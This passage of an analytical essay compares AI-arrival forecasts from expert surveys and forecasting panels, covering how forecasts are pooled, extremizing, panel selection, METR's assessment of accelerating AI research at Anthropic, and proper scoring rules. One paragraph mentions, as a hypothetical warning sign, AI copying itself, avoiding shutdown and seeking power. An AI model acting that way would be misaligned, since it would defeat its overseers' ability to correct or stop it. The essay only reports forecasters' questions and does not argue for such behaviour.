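Averaging Dana's and Emil's probabilities keeps Dana's early dates and Emil's late ones. Averaging their years gives a curve between the two forecasts, with a standard deviation of 10 years, the average of theirs. Although both methods use the same two forecasts, their medians are ten years apart. Someone who expects the technology in 20 years matches the panel's median under one method and is a decade earlier than it under the other.

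Averaging forecasters' years works badly for distant technologies because some forecasters' probabilities never reach 50%, leaving no year to average, and others give extremely distant years. Among ESPAI respondents who gave a year for a 50% chance of full automation, the median answer was 70 years away and the mean was about 784,000. Fewer than 400 people answered in that format, so a single answer of 300 million years would have been enough to produce that mean. The median avoids this problem. It also gives the same curve whether we take the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability, and Adamczewski preferred it mainly for this convenience.

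Readers can easily confuse the width of the panel's curve with the shaded band often drawn around it. Grace and colleagues drew a 95% band around ESPAI's average curve to show how much the average might have changed with a different sample of researchers. The band narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because many more people took part, even though their views did not converge. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot.

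### How much of the width is disagreement

Dana and Emil disagree far more than the members of many real panels do. In their survey on the economic effects of AI, Karger and colleagues asked economists for the 10%, 50% and 90% points of their forecasts. They fitted a distribution to each person's answers, averaged these into a pooled distribution, and split the total variance into uncertainty within each economist and disagreement between economists. The last column below, calculated from that split, shows how much wider the pooled distribution is than that of an economist whose own variance is average.

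| Economists' forecast | Own uncertainty | Disagreement | Extra width of the pooled curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 84% | 16% | 9% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 80% | 20% | 12% |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 88% | 12% | 6% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 60% | 40% | 29% |

Pooling makes little difference to the width for economic growth, so an economist whose range is much narrower than the panel's is unusually confident. For Dana and Emil, pooling adds about 105% to the width. LEAP's questions about AI fall in between. The 51% share that Murphy and colleagues attributed to disagreement would make a pooled curve about 43% wider than a typical member's. Unlike the arrival of human-level AI, economic growth has a long and stable record, which the survey displayed beside the question. This probably kept the economists' forecasts close together.

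Karger and colleagues also used the split to find what economists disagree about. For growth in 2030, disagreement about the probability of rapid AI progress contributed 0.3% of the total variance, compared with 16.1% from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon AI will be capable.

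The first figure is small partly because the economists expect AI to matter little for growth by 2030. Their median forecast is 2.0% a year with slow AI progress and 3.3% with rapid progress, so even two people who disagree completely about AI would give similar growth forecasts. Some economists may also have imagined more capable AI than others under the same label, and the calculation would count that as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt it is large, because people's written explanations showed that they read the scenarios similarly.

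### Adamczewski's reanalysis of ESPAI

The choice of formula can move the headline date for AI by decades. In December 2024, Adamczewski recomputed ESPAI's 2023 results with three changes that affect the numbers: merging the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, taking the median of the individual curves instead of the mean, and drawing a more flexible curve through each person's three answers. The original curves could be far from the answers they were fitted to. For example, one respondent gave a probability of 90% for a date 150 years ahead, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Correcting this hardly changed the combined results.

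The published abstract gives 2116 as the 50% date for FAOL, while Adamczewski's table gives 2110, so the table below uses Adamczewski's figures throughout. The third row is a rough estimate of what merging would have produced without the switch to medians. It averages the two published curves, with straight lines between their known points.

| Curve | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean (published) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
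| FAOL, mean (published) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, mean (estimate) | about 2037 | about 2080 | long after 2110 |
| Both questions merged, median (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Merging explains the most noticeable change, the move from 2047 to 2073. The estimated curve in the third row already reaches 50% around 2080, and switching to the median makes that date slightly earlier. Adamczewski's own check also supports this explanation, because applying the new method to each question separately gives 50% years very close to the published ones.

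Using the median instead of the mean mostly narrows the range of dates in the combined forecast. It moves the 20% date from about 2037 to 2048 and the 80% date forward to 2103, which is earlier than on either published curve. No averaging of the two published curves could produce such an early 80% date, because their average is still only 65% in 2110. Adamczewski found the same pattern for every milestone examined. The median curve starts below the mean curve because a few optimists raise the mean at early dates, and it ends above the mean curve because a few doubters lower the mean at later dates.

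*Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* used the reanalysis to argue that the usual reports make experts sound too optimistic, and offered a bet to people whose dates are much earlier than the median expert's. This is a fair criticism of quoting HLMI alone, but it gives no reason to think that averaging had hidden a later view. The 50% date is later because the reanalysis also counts a second question, whose answers were always later. At the 80% point, the new curve is seven years earlier than the HLMI curve.

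Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean, moderate confidence in merging the questions, and very high confidence in showing how widely the respondents differ, which does not change the combined curve. The middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. An individual who gives 50% for 2048 is well above the combined figure of 20% but still within the middle half of the researchers surveyed.

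### Pooling separate evidence

Summarizing what a panel believes is different from working out what forecast its members' combined knowledge would justify. The average of their forecasts can differ from that forecast even when each member's own forecast is justified by what that member knows.

Suppose two engineers are judging whether a new battery will reach mass production, and both start at 50%. One studies the chemistry and the other the factory, and each arrives at 80%, which raises their odds from 1:1 to 4:1. If their findings are independent, meaning that one would not help predict the other once the outcome is known, the odds multiply to 16:1, or 94%. If both engineers had instead read the same laboratory report, the second forecast would add no information and the answer would remain 80%. All three formulas give 80% in both cases.

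Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out the conditions under which each formula is correct. Multiplying odds is right for independent evidence, provided that everyone started from the same probability and drew the right conclusion from what they saw. Because each person's odds include the starting odds, we have to divide the repeated part out. For two people:

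combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ ÷ starting odds

The geometric mean of odds is right when both people are repeating the same evidence, while the ordinary mean is right when only one of several alternatives applies and we don't know which. Dana and Emil fit the second case fairly well if they differ because one of them has the correct picture of the technology and we think each is equally likely to be that person. A pooled curve with a standard deviation of 23 years then accurately describes what we know. It would be too wide if they instead had different pieces of evidence about the same process.

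The battery example also shows why averages tend to be too cautious, even when each forecaster is calibrated. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such questions, half turn out "yes", and two engineers with independent evidence each say either 80% or 20%. Both are calibrated, so four in five of the events each one calls 80% likely happen. They both say 80% on about 340 questions, and about 320 of those turn out "yes", so their average is 80% but the events happen 94% of the time. On about 340 other questions, their average is 20% but only 6% of the events happen.

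Ranjan and Gneiting proved a general form of this result in 2010, following related work by Hora. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts (2017)* describes the average as "on average, not extreme enough". *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts (2015)* extends the result to weighted averages of other kinds of forecast, such as forecasts of a quantity. The effect grows with disagreement, and *Forecast combinations (2022)*, a review of fifty years of research, concludes from this that choosing people with diverse views can improve a panel's single best guess while making its stated probabilities worse. Karger and colleagues knew about the problem but still averaged, because correcting for it would have removed the disagreement they wanted to measure.

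### Pushing averages outward

A common remedy is to push the average away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. One way is to multiply the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1. A factor of 2 turns an average of 80% into 94%, which is correct for the two engineers with independent evidence. A factor of 1.5 turns it into 89%, which might suit two people whose evidence partly overlaps.

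In 2014, Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for moving an average forecast closer to 0% or 100%, summarized in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026). One is that people hold partly independent information. The other is that the probability scale has ends, so someone who should say 98% can err upward by at most two points but downward by many more, and careless errors pull the average toward the middle. The same year, Satopää and colleagues used data to estimate how far to move the average, and both groups improved the scores of tournament forecasts. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) objects that such methods start with an average that doesn't match how people form forecasts and then correct it, so they reveal little beyond how large the correction should be.

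Moving a combined forecast further from 50% makes it overconfident when the panelists share their evidence. If two engineers each forecast 80% after reading the same report, raising the combined forecast to 94% counts the report twice. A panel of AI researchers who have all seen the same benchmark results is probably closer to this case than to one with independent evidence, but nobody has measured how close.

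Moving the average further from 50% also backfires when the panelists are overconfident. Suppose the two engineers have independent evidence that justifies 80% each, but both exaggerate and say 94%. The correct joint answer is 94%, so their plain average is already right, and doubling its log-odds would give 99.6%. If they exaggerated more, the average would need to be moved toward 50% instead.

The least obvious failure occurs when the starting probability is low. Suppose a milestone has a 5% chance of arriving next year before anyone looks into it. Two people investigate separately, and each finds enough evidence to raise the figure to 20%. By the formula above, their combined evidence justifies 54%. Pushing their average of 20% away from 50%, with a factor of 2, gives 6%. The correction should have raised the average instead, because both people had moved up from 5%. Forecasts of a technology's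 arrival in any particular year often start from a low figure like this, so a rule tuned on questions that start near 50% could make those forecasts much less accurate.

Pushing every point on an arrival curve away from 50% makes the curve steeper without moving its median year. A factor of 2 would reduce ESPAI's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 to about 1% and keep the 50% date at 2047. Underconfidence from averaging could therefore explain why a panel gives more weight than an individual to very early and very late dates, but not why the individual's median is twenty years earlier.

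### Tests of the formulas on settled questions

Researchers can compare the mean and median of a set of forecasts when they know the outcomes. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Counting correct yes-or-no calls is too crude, because methods that give different probabilities can still make the same call. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, Tammet and colleagues get 55% from the mean, 57% from the geometric mean of odds and 63% from multiplying the odds, all of which count as "yes".

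In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. For each question, they combined thirty forecasts, then only the ten or twenty that looked best by measures such as the forecaster's past accuracy. The median was generally more accurate than the mean. Removing forecasts with poorly reasoned explanations helped little, especially with the median, because a few extreme forecasts barely affect it.

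The choice of averaging method makes almost no difference when the forecasts come from similar sources. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, ran many copies of an AI forecasting system on the same questions and combined their answers. The mean scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and a mean that leaves out the most extreme answers 0.1142. Moving the forecasts away from 50% did help, because the language models' answers were too close to it, sometimes 60% when something nearer 85% was justified.

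Peng and colleagues learned a weight for each forecaster from earlier questions. They compared 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In 11 groups, a weighted combination of two weaker forecasters beat the strongest one in the group. The learned weights mattered, but adding more forecasters did not reliably help. The weights could also make the combined forecast more or less extreme, depending on the forecasters' past results.

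A panel on the distant future has no such record to learn from. The tournament questions were open for weeks or months, and the weights that worked best for them may work poorly for a technology that might take fifty years. If full automation becomes feasible by 2073, ESPAI's mean of 25% will get a better Brier score than its median of 10%, and otherwise the median will score better. Either result would be only one data point about which formula to trust.

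## Comparing what the individual and the panel know

If an individual and a panel answer the same question and the arithmetic doesn't explain why their forecasts differ, one may know something the other doesn't. To check this, a reader needs to find out who answered the panel's survey and when, what information was available to them by then, and how much of it the individual had also seen.

### Who answered the survey

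About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for ESPAI in 2023 did not respond, and they may have known or expected different things from those who did. AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page.

Grace and colleagues also looked up details of many people who hadn't replied and found that most groups responded at similar rates, with a few exceptions. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate, so they gave roughly 6.6% of the answers despite being about 10% of the researchers. Even if women's average probability of human-level AI by some year were ten percentage points below men's, correcting the imbalance would lower the panel's mean by only a third of a point. People with undergraduate degrees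 from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate, and those who answered expected human-level AI earlier than other respondents did. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date than ESPAI's, which would make the gap with a bold individual a little smaller.

Opinions are harder to check than demographics, because nobody knows what the nonrespondents think. Critics mostly suspect that researchers worried about AI were more likely to respond. AI Impacts tested this by looking only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5%, the same as the whole panel's. This is good evidence that an excess of worried researchers did not raise the panel's risk figure. It is much weaker evidence about the panel's predicted dates for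 AI, since someone can expect AI soon without having thought about its effects on society.

Selection is a bigger concern in XPT. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament report quoted in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore have little to do with expertise and come instead from their belonging to different communities, with different reading and different friends.

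### Expertise in AI and expertise in forecasting

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in XPT, felt at least as well informed about AI risk as the experts in the discussions, and didn't notice any with substantial machine learning expertise. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account at length. McCluskey met only a small fraction of the 169 participants, but his account is plausible because most of XPT's experts worked on other risks.

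Expertise in AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting it. Someone who trains AI systems knows which methods work and what recent models still get wrong. Forecasting when every job will be automated also requires a view on investment, chip supply and the tasks that have resisted automation, as well as practice in turning such views into probabilities. AI Impacts doesn't claim that its respondents have this skill, and recommends treating their answers as rough estimates. The superforecasters do have practice with probabilities, but they earned their title on questions that resolved within about two years.

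LEAP allows a rough test of how much technical knowledge matters. If people who build AI knew much more about its future than others do, LEAP's computer scientists and AI industry staff should differ clearly from its economists and policy specialists, but they rarely do. The superforecasters are usually close to the experts as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025, the experts tended to expect more progress whenever the two groups differed. But a few months later, the superforecasters expected faster progress on one measure of AI's abilities. They thought that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. An information gap could explain the public's much later date, since most people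 don't follow such measures, but the two-year difference between superforecasters and experts is harder to explain that way.

People who agree on a forecast may not have the same information. The Forecasting Research Institute found that LEAP panelists with similar forecasts often gave conflicting reasons. Some thought that high company valuations and the rush to build data centers were signs of a bubble, while others thought that AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. If AI companies' revenue grew quickly, only the people who had expected a bubble would have much to reconsider.

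### The age of the answers

ESPAI's results can be out of date by the time they are published. AI Impacts ran a round in 2024 and published it in 2026, so "a 2026 survey of AI researchers" may contain opinions from two years earlier. The well-known 2047 date for human-level AI comes from the October 2023 round, and it was 13 years earlier than the date given in the previous round, which took place only about a year before. When opinion changes this fast, a two-year delay could account for much of a gap between ESPAI's forecast and that of someone writing today.

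LEAP publishes faster, but its forecasts can still become outdated within weeks. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, its panelists forecast the best AI score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030. The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the set contained only 15 problems and the new model had solved five. Before that, four models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them.

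News can arrive while a survey is open. In the round that ended on May 11, 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year, the longest software tasks on which AI succeeds 80% of the time would be those that take a human 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on the same measure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Panelists who answered in April made their forecasts without this result, which was available only in the last three days of the round.

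The best evidence on how panelists respond to news comes from a question about AI's importance in 2040 that LEAP repeated after nine months. The scale puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 for experts, 0.39 for superforecasters and 0.07 for the public. The superforecasters started 0.36 below the experts and finished 0.17 below, closing about half the gap. We would expect this if both groups followed the same news and the superforecasters had more catching up to do.

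These average changes are small, but individual answers moved in both directions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of people stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Either the same nine months of news persuaded some people that AI will matter less, or many people can't reproduce their earlier answer. This was the first question that LEAP repeated, so there is no similar figure for how far the same panelists have moved their dates for AGI.

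### How the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project changes its dates more often, and not always in the same direction. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A few months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. On November 10, less than three months later, everyone on the team thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

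Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

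The public part of the evidence is mainly an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
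| Overall judgment, including redacted evidence | about 2 times |

The range in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR thought that most of the alternatives in the second row fit the data about equally well, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate also applies only to well-defined tasks, which people who hear about it through the news may miss. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduces the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

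A faster pace could have many causes, and only some of them would make progress speed up further. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, close to the result of assigning AI 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

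This was far more than they had expected. Their most aggressive forecast from August gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 times or more by November. They then kept only the futures simulated by their model that matched the new figure. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates were later, because this implied that the speedup was growing less steeply. Simpler methods, such as extending recent trends in how much of Anthropic's research AI can do, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

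Keeping only the matching futures treats the 1.7 as correct, when it might be an error in measurement. Suppose METR's methods would give such a high reading 80% of the time if AI had really sped up progress that much, and 10% of the time if it hadn't. Starting from 4%, the probability that the speedup was real would be:

(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

If a false reading had only a 2% chance, the answer would be just over 60%. How much the report should change someone's estimate depends heavily on how often an investigation like METR's would be wrong, and on whether the original 4% was reasonable. Lifland and colleagues looked for flaws in their model that would explain the surprise, but reached no firm conclusion.

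Other informed readers were less surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that the report prompted only minor changes of mind because people inside the companies had been giving the same warning for months. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for a new model had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, whereas the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

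### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can't check most of the case for METR's conclusions. METR was free to share its highest-level findings about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the current acceleration. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report and has seen only the public version.

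A second document, Anthropic's August risk report, gives some idea of how much the public can miss. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as large but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. After reading that version, METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models from July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

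So some Anthropic staff knew more than METR, and METR knew more than the AI Futures Project. The project knew more than LEAP's panelists only because it made its forecast later. The panelists answered in April and May, and METR's report was public by November. If this difference in information explains the gap between the two forecasts, LEAP's date for AGI should move much earlier the next time the organizers survey the panelists. If the date stays near 2050 after they have had time to read the report, they must either distrust it or think it has little bearing on AGI.

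### Objections to the 2027 inference

An informed panelist has good reasons to revise their forecast less than the AI Futures Project did, one of which concerns compute. Researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to train the final model, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out a large increase in compute for experiments. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that if this compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have been 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers have become more productive has an obvious reason to give them more computers. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that such an increase would bring AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

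Tadepalli infers this increase from Anthropic's incentives and hasn't observed it. AI also arguably still caused the acceleration if the company bought the computers because AI had made its staff more productive. The distinction matters for a forecast because more computers cost money and take time to install, so the acceleration they provide can't compound as easily.

Another objection is that the speedup implies an implausible increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra explains why the increase is so large. AI capabilities depend on training compute and on better methods. If training compute grows as before, doubling the overall rate of progress requires methods to improve perhaps two or three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labor and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments stays on trend, labor must speed up by the square of that figure, or four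 to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten times. This is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in informal emoji polls.

Tadepalli at first accepted this reasoning, with a labor speedup of seven times, and then worked out its implications. In the model that Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Making labor seven times faster multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9, and losing 91% of the compute for experiments would cancel that gain. Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 91% of that compute to losing its best AI models, but Tadepalli doubts its researchers would accept that trade. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 30%. Putting 30% into the same formula gives a labor speedup of only about 1.3 times.

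The OpenAI figure is probably too low for this purpose, since it compares the newest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful. It also comes from a different company. But the difference between 1.3 and 12 shows how little we learn about the speedup by asking the people who experience it.

The acceleration may also have an older cause. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models had a similar speedup only in late 2025. If Anthropic just benefited from this training later, its progress would stay at the new rate instead of accelerating further. This explanation is consistent with METR's view that other factors played a large role in late 2025, but not with its view that AI was the main cause a year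 later. Most of the evidence for that later view is redacted.

The most important objection for a comparison with LEAP is that METR studied AI research, not work in general. Tadepalli notes that people who expect AGI later often accept that AI will soon do AI research, but think that obstacles such as a lack of data from other fields will slow progress elsewhere. METR's report has no evidence on this. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise takes the report as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. A panelist could therefore accept all of METR's conclusions and bring forward their date for a superhuman AI researcher by several years, but hardly change their date for AGI in every office job.

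### When sharing information doesn't close the gap

People who disagree only because they have seen different evidence should move closer together once they share it. Participants in the XPT had months to share evidence and could earn bonuses for persuading others, but the experts and superforecasters still ended far apart. The median probability they gave for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and about 0.4% among superforecasters.

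It's unclear how much information the participants exchanged. They recalled waiting more than a week for replies, reading hastily written notes and dealing with teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames. McCluskey thought the discussion was spread too thinly across 59 questions to reach the important disagreements. But when the organizers went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of them kept their forecasts, which slow discussion can't explain.

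XPT's questions also differed in how much past data could help answer them. As Astral Codex Ten observes, the groups gave similar answers when they could extend a clear record, such as how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency or how fast the climate is warming. They also largely agreed about how AI would score on three benchmarks by 2030, but they disagreed about events with no precedent. Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of this disagreement. When the organizers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1%, still well below the experts' 3%.

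In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, with much closer contact between participants. It chose 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

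| | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% | about 330 |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% | about 210 |

Even this small movement was partly due to outside events. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

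The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organizers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and many kinds of AI progress, though often debated, mattered less. The concerned group most wanted to know whether researchers would learn to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, while the sceptics most wanted to know about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

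A question could have moved the forecasters much on average only if they already expected it to. The organizers give the example of a sceptic who forecasts 1% and sees a 20% chance of some warning sign. The sceptic would go up to 3.37% if the sign appeared and down to 0.41% if it didn't, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 1% again. Even after the warning, the sceptic would be far below the concerned group.

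The other 95% of the gap includes everything that one question resolving by 2030 could not settle, so it does not measure the effect of worldview. The organizers give no percentage for worldview, but they describe several differences in starting assumptions. Sceptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

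People who start with different probabilities can still disagree after seeing the same evidence, even if they agree on how strong it is. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies a person's odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Suppose two people put the probability of a catastrophe at 25% and 0.10%, which are odds of 1 to 3 and 1 to 999, and both then see evidence that multiplies their odds by ten. Their new odds are 10 to 3 and 10 to 999, or about 77% and 1%. The ratio between their odds is unchanged, but the gap in percentage points has roughly tripled.

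The same group of 22 shows how this can affect dates. The two sides gave similar probabilities that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 88% for the concerned and 90% for the sceptics. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the concerned gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

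One of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The organizers think this is mostly because people expect trusted peers to change their views only for good reasons, but they could not rule out that some participants simply follow their group.

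## Comparing what each forecaster is rewarded for

Two people with the same information can publish different forecasts if one gains from predicting an early date and the other from predicting a late one. Rewards also affect how much work people put into a forecast. This comparison starts with a payment that gives forecasters no reason to distort their answers.

### Paying for honest probabilities

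The Brier score (the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome) has this property. Suppose Farah believes that a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of next year. An organizer pays her $100, minus $100 times her Brier score. Her average penalty depends on what she says:

| Farah's answer | Score if it arrives (30% likely) | Score if it doesn't (70% likely) | Average score |
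|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If b is her belief and r is her answer, the average score is:

b(1 − b) + (r − b)²

Only the second part depends on Farah's answer, and it is zero only when she says what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper, and many rules that look fair lack it. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, Farah's average penalty would be 0.3 + 0.4r, which is lowest when she says 0%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a similar example with a die. Under a naive score, someone who knows that the chance of a six is about 17% does better on average by predicting 5%.

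Under the Brier score, forecasters lose little by reporting a probability slightly different from the one they believe. If Farah believes 30% but says 35%, she loses an average of 25 cents. Someone who believes 0.4% but says 3%, roughly the gap between XPT's superforecasters and its AI experts on extinction from AI, loses about 7 cents. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that incentives don't explain that gap, since nobody would bother to adjust such small probabilities for a little money or credit. This is a convincing defense against the charge of gaming, but it also means that money did little to make those answers precise.

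For a distant milestone, even this weak incentive mostly disappears. At 4% interest, $100 paid in 2060 is worth about $26 in 2026, and the forecaster has to trust that the organizer will still exist. Money may also be worth much more or less to forecasters if AGI arrives than if it doesn't, so they may care about their score in only one of those futures. In the extreme case of extinction, a forecaster who gives it a 3% chance is paid only if it doesn't happen, so they earn most by saying 0%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as one of "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

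### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts when no outcome is available. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which an organizer recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, which the organizer can pay immediately.

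Rewarding forecasters for matching each other draws out honest beliefs only if they expect honest work from each other. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modeling. Each answer is stable because anyone who changes it alone loses the prize. The first two stop being stable if everybody knows that one of the three always does careful research and expects such research to lead everyone to the same number, because the others must then do the research too in order to match.

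Private information is a harder problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in a language few people know should ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. The proposed remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). This works better for articles than for unusual judgments about evidence that everyone has already seen, and such judgments are what usually separate a bold individual from a panel.

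The pull toward an expected consensus can be put in numbers. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right with weight a and about the prize with weight c, and dislikes squared errors in both. The best answer is then:

(a × own belief + c × expected median of the others) ÷ (a + c)

In the model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters have no reason to expect others' forecasts to differ from their own, so they do best by reporting what they believe. But suppose Goran gives AGI a 50% chance by 2035 and expects the other team's median to be 20%. If he cares equally about reporting his own belief and winning the prize for matching that median, he will say 35%. If the prize matters three times as much to him, he will say about 28%. If the others hold views like his but also think their views are unusual, the panel can settle on a figure that few of its members believe.

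People do misjudge their peers this way. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people about the arrival of computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants gave their own probability that such systems will exist by 2040, and also guessed the median answer of their own expert group:

| Group | People | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
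|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields | 20 | 33% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30% | 15% |

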